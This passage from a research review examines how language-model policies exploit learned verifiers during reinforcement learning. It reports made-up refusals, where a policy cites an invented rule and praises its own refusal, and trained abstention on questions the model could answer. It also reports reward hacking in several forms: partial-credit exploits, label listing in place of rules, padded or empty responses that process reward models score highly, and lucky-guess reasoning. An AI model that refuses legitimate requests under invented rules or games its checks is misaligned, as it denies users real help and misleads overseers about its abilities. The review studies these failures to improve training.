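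The exploitation rate can rise even if the verifier doesn't become less accurate. Suppose that early in training the policy learns to meet 20 new criteria between two checkpoints, and the verifier also credits 10 that the policy has not met. The exploitation rate is then 10/30, or 33%. If the policy later meets only five new criteria between checkpoints and the verifier still wrongly credits 10, the rate is 10/15, or 67%. Whether or not the verifier becomes less accurate, the validity of gains falls because real improvement makes up a shrinking share of the rise in score. The exploitation rate is not an exact measure of this, since it leaves out credits that the policy loses between checkpoints.

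### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the judges against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by science experts. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while the strong verifier scored 80 in both, within the range of the panel's members.

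The weak verifier is therefore worse by human standards too. But when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong verifier credited, these figures give little reason to think the panel is right. Some of the strong verifier's 15–28% may well be the panel's own errors. The experts graded responses from older models on different rubrics, so the comparison is only approximate.

HealthBench provides a check that uses neither the panel nor the training verifiers. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. When trained against the weak verifier, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, although their published scores give 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

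### Three ways to earn false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. An example criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

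- Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases): the response mentions the rise in plasma but not the dilution, and the verifier gives full credit.
- Implied content (34.6%): the response never makes the required claim, but the verifier infers it from context.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the response discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy, and the verifier accepts the general topic in place of the specific claim.

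The grading instructions required every judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. The weak verifier still made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both verifiers and in both domains, and barely changed during training.

Huang's policy learned to produce a kind of output that ordinary answers don't contain, whereas Mahmoud's policies wrote more of what the weak verifier already overrated. This may explain why static agreement was a good guide to validity during training in Mahmoud's study and a poor one in Huang's. A test on ordinary responses can reveal the errors a verifier makes on them, which a policy may later exploit. In Mahmoud's study, the verifier with 92% agreement retained its validity much better than the one with 76–83%. This evidence is limited, because Mahmoud and colleagues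 compared only two verifiers and did one run for each combination of verifier and domain.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a verifier that applies a rubric perfectly can reward only what the rubric lists. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the base model's responses with those of the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

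The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, including 3.6% for factual correctness. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

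Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the content criteria made more false claims in total, but about the same share of their claims was false. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from the larger number of claims.

The instructions for the judges without rubrics favored brevity. These judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to rank a short, accurate response above a long list containing several errors. A reader who wanted exhaustive coverage might prefer the trained policy. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the fall in conciseness, because few patients would choose a less accurate answer for the sake of completeness.

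A weak verifier that gives credit for touching on the right topic adds what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, because the score rises although the response has not met the criterion. A rubric that hardly counts accuracy has a different problem, which he calls construct underrepresentation. In Koretz's terms, factual correctness has a test weight of 3.6% and a far greater inference weight. The policy's behavior resembles reallocation in schools, because the policy really did improve at what the rubrics emphasized.

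A better verifier reduces the first problem but doesn't fix the rubric's omissions. With the weak verifier, the overall rating from judges without rubrics fell by 2.26 points in the medical run and 1.65 in the science run. With the strong verifier, it still fell by 0.95 in the medical run and 0.31 in the science run. If we take those ratings as the true reward, all four runs meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, because each policy ended below its starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so their results don't show how much of the decline better rubrics would prevent.

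An outside benchmark can have the same omission. Training with the strong verifier raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31 in this comparison, but its overall rating from judges without rubrics fell from 4.64 to 4.41 on the same questions. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors than the training rubrics did, but about three-quarters of its weight still rewards including content.

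### Runs in which the scores stayed together

Some verifiers stay valid during training because they reject the worthless outputs that a policy is likely to produce by chance. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking in a run with a discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues used a verifier of this type that accepted each of their 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

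In other runs, the verifier may stay valid because the policy has little to gain from exploiting it. In Lyu's experiments, policies exploited judges only on hard problems. The judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems early in training, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7–2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, so the same exploit received only 0.7–0.8. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

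Limiting how the policy changes can help too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored answers to GSM8K problems from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores climbed sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy filled its answers with stray brackets and tags. Either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients prevented most of this. But KL penalties do not always work. Mahmoud's runs with the weak verifier diverged despite a small KL penalty, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that a KL penalty did not prevent hacking in its experiments.

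That study also shows how two scores can rise together for the wrong reason. The researchers trained smaller judges on the verdicts of a large reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference, where 100 is perfect, then trained policies against that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score of the policies |
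|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement again did not predict the result. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but policies trained against it still ended up hacking. The 4B judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement.

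The high scores in the last two rows are misleading, as the policies' outputs show. The researchers inspected 100 responses from a policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added a note approving its own refusal. The reference judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy. The policy also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. The training judge had learned its reasoning from the reference judge, so it probably learned some of the same blind spots, and a policy that exploited them could fool both. Agreement between the two judges' scores is therefore good evidence of validity only if the reference judge would reject what the policy has learned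 to do.

Average scores can also hide a failure that affects only one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which received half the reward of an accepted answer. One judge accepted only answers in which it had very high confidence, and it had low confidence in answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 such questions correctly among its 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of the answers. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in its training set.

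When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of those capitals. To confirm what caused the refusals, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. The model refused 31% of questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 97% when all 12 were rejected. Egashira's policies could avoid false negatives by writing correct answers in another form, but these models had no accepted way to name a former capital and could earn a guaranteed half-reward by abstaining.

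The judge's mistakes about individual answers spread much less to new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually memorized it only for that question, much as the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment didn't help with other exercises. The effect was 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 on new ones.

Neither accuracy nor the overall abstention rate showed that the models had stopped naming former capitals they had known. Models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models whose correct answers had been rejected at random, but their refusals were concentrated in the topics the judges doubted. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they doubted many of the same answers. When the reward was a majority vote of five judges, the two models that Yue and Vance trained still refused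 to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

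## Right answers and unsound reasoning

A circle of radius 2 has an area of 4π. A model that mistakenly uses the circumference formula, 2πr, also gets 4π, so a verifier that checks only the final answer will accept it. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a lucky guess. They collected several models' responses to 2,500 science and engineering questions, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

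The verifier checks the final answer correctly but doesn't check the reasoning, which is a case of construct underrepresentation. The reasoning is like the four topics in the earlier school example that never appeared on the state test. Pupils got worse at those topics because the tested ones took up their lesson time. Reasoning and answers don't compete in this way, since sound reasoning is often the best way to get the right answer. A final-answer reward therefore encourages sound reasoning indirectly, to the extent that the model needs it to answer correctly.

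### When sound reasoning earns more

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, put this argument into mathematical form. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning gets the right answer, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

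sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. The difference α − β is the quantity J from the work on random errors, if we treat the answer check as a verifier of reasoning that rejects sound work with probability 1 − α and accepts unsound work with probability β.

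The theorem averages over all unsound reasoning, so it doesn't rule out the spread of one kind. Suppose 30% of responses reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, 60% reason badly and are right 20% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut that always passes. β is then 0.31, well below α. But the shortcut has an average advantage of 1.02, compared with 0.82 for sound reasoning, so training makes both more common but favours the shortcut. If shortcuts come to make up more than seven-eighths of the unsound responses, β exceeds α and sound reasoning starts to become less common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

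### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and ask for a general rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and checks the resulting labels. A model can therefore pass without finding a general rule, by listing the correct label for each train ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on).

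The researchers detect such lists with isomorphic perturbation testing, which gives every train and car a new name, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and checks the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that names train 0 fails. The test also detects lists written as rules, such as GPT-5's definition of an eastbound train as one containing any of several individually named cars.

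The test covered 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The table gives results for some of the models on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column, the sum of the other two, is what the usual verifier would have reported.

| Model | Found a rule | Passed only by listing | Accepted by the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
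| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The usual verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5, although nano found a rule for only 3% of these tasks. Over 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks, probably because models resort to listing when they can't find a rule.

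None of the eight models that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards used a shortcut, though the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always lead to listing. Two OLMo-3 models trained this way never did it, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, did it on 13 of the 1,000 tasks.

Two training runs give better evidence about the cause. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and differed only in the verifier. With the usual verifier, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. The score before renaming then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the reward came from the renamed tasks, the gap stayed close to zero. However, renaming only catches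 outputs that refer to individual objects. A model could still pass by describing each eastbound train's particular combination of colours and loads, which would be little better than listing the trains.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Helff's test examines the final output. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to examine the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

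Causal importance shows whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the answer it reached with the full text. They compare this with the probability after all T tokens, p_T:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model assigns its answer a 95% probability before it starts to reason and that probability doesn't change, causal importance is zero.

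Sufficiency measures whether a reader could derive the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the text and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. This is a lenient test, since GPT-4o-mini can fill in missing steps. Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct.

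In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with final-answer rewards on 40 tasks, including matrix operations, geometry and logic puzzles. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Because each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks, the results show that training doesn't reliably improve reasoning, not that it usually worsens it. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

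On the matrix tasks, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. To find out whether the model needed its reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copy without reasoning did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, it did 18 points worse. The reasoning therefore mostly became empty where the model could do without it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the answer hard to check by reading the reasoning.

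A model may stop writing out its reasoning altogether and still be rewarded. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing reasoning partway through training and still earned its reward for correct formatting. Models first trained on written examples of reasoning mostly kept their own reasoning coherent, although one variant's grew steadily shorter.

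Examples also helped in Yu's experiments. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning by a stronger model, o3-mini, before the reinforcement learning. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65 with 64 examples, compared with less than 0.1 with none. Adding either measure to the reward raised that measure and usually the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and the score still improved.

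### Evidence that reasoning improves

Wen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a different measure. Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. When K is large, an untrained model often matches or beats the same model after reinforcement learning, which some take as evidence that training adds no new reasoning ability. But a large K gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Suppose an untrained model is right 2% of the time, but only a tenth of those right answers come from sound reasoning. Its Pass@100 is 87%, but its chance of producing at least one sound solution in 100 attempts is 18%.

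They therefore count a response only if the answer is right and a judge model rates the reasoning correct and complete. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school pupils. It showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, and its advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks.

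In one training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but accuracy still overstated the model's progress. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, though a substantial fraction of those responses contained flawed reasoning.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions had no tagged error, compared with 0% for the base model. This comparison is weak evidence, because the measure gives zero to any solution with a wrong answer, and the base model got all of these problems wrong. GPT-4o's error classifications also matched human labels only 57.8% of the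 time. The researchers themselves argue that a solution can have no local errors in its steps and still be invalid.

The studies disagree partly because they define good reasoning differently:

| Study | What counts as good reasoning | After training on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | It changes the model's answer, or a reader can derive the answer from it | Mixed across 40 tasks |
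| Helff and colleagues | The resulting rule still works after renaming | Levels off while the reward rises |
| Wen and colleagues | A judge finds it correct and complete, and the answer is right | Improves on AIME, not on Minerva |
| Samineni and colleagues | A judge finds no error, and the answer is right | Improves |

A solution could pass Wen's judge even if the model had settled on its answer before writing a word, in which case the written solution would not have affected the answer. The tasks also differ. Few models can guess the answer to an AIME problem, so sound reasoning earns much more reward there than unsound reasoning. Yu's model could learn many of its puzzles without writing anything down, and Helff's could pass every task with a list. The results are compatible if final-answer rewards improve reasoning mainly where there is no easier way to get the answer accepted.

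### Scoring each step

A more direct approach is to reward the steps, using learned verifiers called process reward models. Some learn from people's labels of individual steps, and others from automatic labels. To label a step automatically, a program has a model finish the solution from there many times and records how often it reaches the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that these automatic labels measure the chance of later success, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step that the model usually corrects would get a good score. Process reward models also generalize poorly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark, ProcessBench, on which they did worse than ordinary language models with suitable instructions when the problems differed from the reward models' training data.

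Turning step scores into a reward can also let a model raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. Suppose a solution has four sound steps worth 0.5 each and one wrong step worth −1, for a total of 1. Adding four harmless restatements of the problem at 0.5 each raises the total to 3, although the solution is still wrong.

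Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show this with a nine-step solution from their training data. The first three steps only planned the work and scored well, but the calculation that followed contained errors. Summing the step scores gave the first step a credit of 2.54 and the last −0.32, so training encouraged planning and discouraged solving. Training with this method collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

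Their remedy is to let the weakest step determine the reward, since one wrong step is enough to make a solution unsound. They multiply each step's score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−scoreⱼ / T)

With T at 0.1, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. In the invented example, the reward is then about −1 with or without the restatements. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 49.3 without using reference answers, slightly above the 48.3 it averaged when trained with final-answer rewards.

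Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the run that used only step scores later failed. At about training step 270, the share of right answers dropped sharply while the step scores rose. The policy had begun to give empty responses or write things like "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a line did not account for the lack of a solution after it. When the researchers added final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3. But a run that used another base model and doubled the step scores still collapsed, after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses.

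Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness in a different process reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, with the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's entire response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it has no weak step to lower the reward. Using the lowest step score prevents padding, but it can't penalize missing steps.

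A second process reward model estimated the chance of eventual success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. This policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low it is hardly evidence of better reasoning. Both runs trained a small model on very hard problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward with correct solutions.

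Step rewards can make reasoning worse even when they improve answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. It answered 64% of test problems correctly, compared with 54% when the reward depended only on the answer. But its solutions were longer, and only 22% were logically valid, compared with 40% under the answer-only reward. These validity figures come from 45 problems. When the reward was weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer, 61% of answers were correct and 60% of solutions were valid.

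### Requiring a sound derivation as well

Wang and colleagues give a reward only if the answer is right and a verifier finds the derivation sound. An empty or evasive response earns nothing, because it has no right answer. They trained two base models with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and compared this reward with one in which the same verifier checked only the answer. The stricter reward raised the average on seven benchmarks from 37.1 to 41.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved on six of the benchmarks but fell from 41.3 to 31.6 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All seven benchmarks grade final answers, so the experiment shows that checking derivations can produce more right answers, but not whether the models' reasoning became sounder.

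Researchers built the PRIME benchmark to choose a verifier for this kind of training. It contains 2,530 solutions that experts marked for both the answer and the derivation. The researchers then trained policies with five of the verifiers they had tested, and also with the rule-based Math-Verify.

| Verifier | Accuracy on answers | Accuracy on answer and derivation together | Trained 8B policy | Trained 14B policy |
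|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.7 | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five model-based verifiers, accuracy on answer and derivation together predicted the policies' benchmark averages with an R² of 0.94 for the smaller policy and 0.92 for the larger. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.) Accuracy on answers alone gave only 0.55 and 0.44, because it misses differences like the one between CompassVerifier and the GPT-OSS models. CompassVerifier marked answers nearly as well as they did, but it caught only 5% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark, compared with 46% for GPT-OSS-120B.

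Five verifiers are too few to establish a general rule, and the better ones were also mostly stronger models overall. The fit also excludes Math-Verify. Including it lowers R² to 0.59 for the smaller policy and 0.85 for the larger, because the policies trained with Math-Verify did better than expected from its low benchmark score. Math-Verify's errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, which are less harmful than acceptances of wrong ones.

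The strong correlation may be compatible with Huang's experiment, in which the judge with better static accuracy failed in training. PRIME contains real attempts at problems, including the lucky guesses that a policy naturally produces, so it can show which verifiers would reward such guesses. It is a poor test of which verifiers would accept worthless outputs like those in Huang's run. Wang's runs may also have been too short for such exploits to appear, since each produced only about 300,000 responses, less than a tenth as many as Huang's.

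## Whether stronger or refreshed verifiers restore validity

Wang and colleagues' policies gave more correct answers when trained with verifiers that were better at checking derivations, and Mahmoud's strong rubric verifier kept its validity much better than the weak one. Replacing a failing verifier with a stronger one can therefore help, but only if the new verifier is better at judging the outputs of the policy being trained, and a more capable model isn't always a better judge.

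### Stronger judges

More capable verifiers judge computer programs better. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The training labels came from running the programs. The table gives the verifiers' accuracy on new problems, where guessing would score about 32%.

| Verifier's parameters | Programs like those in training | Programs by stronger models | Programs altered to mislead | Wrong programs nearly correct |
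|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 50% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 67% | 65% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 88% | 84% | 84% | 67% |

Longer reasoning also helped. The largest verifier scored 88% on the first test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but 73% with a limit of 4,096. This verifier did worst on the last test, in which the wrong programs pass 70–90% of their test cases. As a policy improves, its wrong programs may well become more like these, so a verifier could make more mistakes late in training even if the policy never learns an exploit. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train a policy against their verifiers.

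Execution supplied those verifiers with 50,000 reliably labelled lists. Much of the work that developers would like to reward, such as research planning, has no such labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

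The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, only narrowly above chance. No other model's score differed from chance by more than two standard deviations. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Still, if capability and judgment were generally linked, the strongest models should have scored clearly above chance.

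The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, even though the rubric they were given asked them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Those pairs are a tiny sample, but they are the relevant ones for GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

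A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough basis to judge the proposals, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each one and the models couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. The labels are also researchers' preferences, which may not match how the projects would have turned out.

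### Several judges at once

Averaging several judges' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. In the earlier model of a score, V = Q + F + e, suppose four judges have independent noise (e) but all reward the same confident tone (F). Averaging cuts the variance of e from 0.25 to 0.06 but leaves the variance of F at 0.25. The correlation with quality rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and adding more judges could not raise it above 0.89. A policy can still exploit F, because an extra unit of F adds as much to the average as it did to one judge's score.

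Requiring a unanimous verdict has a similar limit. Suppose all the judges accept the same 5% of wrong answers, and each also accepts a random 5% of the rest. One judge then accepts 9.75% of wrong answers, and a unanimous panel of three accepts 5.01%. The panel does well on a static test, but training can make the wrong answers that every judge accepts more common. Unanimity also increases false negatives. If each judge independently rejects 5% of correct answers, a panel of three rejects 14%.

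Language models trained on similar text, or on one another's verdicts, probably share many errors, so a majority vote among them may not correct those errors. Yue and Vance's models still refused to name most of the former capitals they knew, even when a majority of five judges decided the reward. Different kinds of verifier should share fewer errors. An answer checker would reject the "Happy Birthday" responses that Cheng and colleagues' process reward model wrongly rewarded, and using final-answer rewards on some problems kept one of their training runs stable.

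### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

A frozen verifier can't learn from the outputs that fool it. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a loop that uses those outputs as training data, on their small program-writing tasks where execution gives the true reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample 512 programs for the task.
2. Have the learned verifier score them all, and take the 32 with the highest scores.
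3. Run those 32 programs to find their true rewards.
4. Add the results to the verifier's training data and retrain it.

Drift is the average gap between the verifier's score and the true reward on the selected programs. Over ten rounds of the loop, drift fell from 0.101 to 0.075, and the true reward of the top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a frozen verifier, drift stayed at about 0.10 and the true reward fell to 0.125. The loop works because programs that the verifier overrates tend to reach the top 32, where executing them reveals the error.

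Retraining didn't make the verifier sound, because its only inputs were still a program's length and which operations appeared in it. According to the study's figures, running all 512 programs in a single pool and keeping the best would have scored about 0.5. The retraining loop is therefore useful mainly when checking every output is impractical. Retraining also helped in the larger replication. With a weak verifier, the final reward was 0.312 with retraining and 0.180 without it. With a stronger verifier, it was 0.358 with retraining and 0.272 without it.

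Reddy M and Karmakar then tried retraining the verifier during GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MBPP exercises for 400 steps with each of four rewards. One reward came from a learned verifier that stayed frozen. Two came from the same verifier, retrained every 25 steps on a tenth of the policy's recent programs, using labels from execution in one run and from a language-model judge in the other. The fourth came directly from executing the programs.

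| Reward | Score at the end | True reward at the end | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Retrained on execution labels | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Execution | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Against the frozen verifier, the policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but hardly ever worked, and the true reward fell by 0.55 from its peak. Some of that fall had a cause other than the verifier, because the true reward also fell by 0.23 in the run rewarded by execution. The peak is the best stretch of a noisy curve, so some fall is expected, and training may also have become unstable. When the verifier was retrained on execution labels, the fall was 0.27, so retraining prevented most of the additional loss. Retraining on the judge's labels prevented about two-thirds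 as much loss, although those labels were wrong by 0.32 on average. Each reward was tested in only one run.

The errors that the researchers found at each retraining did not give the warning of hacking they had hoped for. The size of those errors had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with how far the score overstated the true reward at the time.

It isn't clear which outputs a developer should label. In the small tasks, 150 labels on top-scored programs improved selection more than 1,500 labels on random ones. On human-written Python programs, where a single verifier covered every problem, 720 labels on top-scored programs helped less than 720 on random ones. Reddy M and Karmakar suspect that the top-scored labels improved the scores of similar programs but worsened the ranking of other programs, though they have not tested this.

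Two simpler ways of using the labels failed. Showing a language-model judge a list of its past errors made its scores less accurate. Fitting a curve from the judge's scores to the true rewards made the scores more accurate on average, but such a curve never changes which output ranks highest. Because the judge had been too harsh on average, the curve also raised most scores, which increased the overrating of the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76.

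### Training verifier and policy together

In Reddy M and Karmakar's loop, every disagreement is settled by execution. Mathematical proofs in ordinary language can't be checked that way, so some projects train the verifier and the policy to improve each other. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs. Training alternates between improving the verification and using it to improve the proofs. It also rewards the model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs get harder to grade, the developers spend more computation on checking them and use the results as new labels for the verifier, without human annotation.

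The project also uses meta-verification, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. A verifier trained only to give bad proofs low marks could get the marks right while inventing the faults. Meta-verification reduces this problem, but it doesn't reveal the faults a verifier overlooks, which are the ones a policy benefits from.

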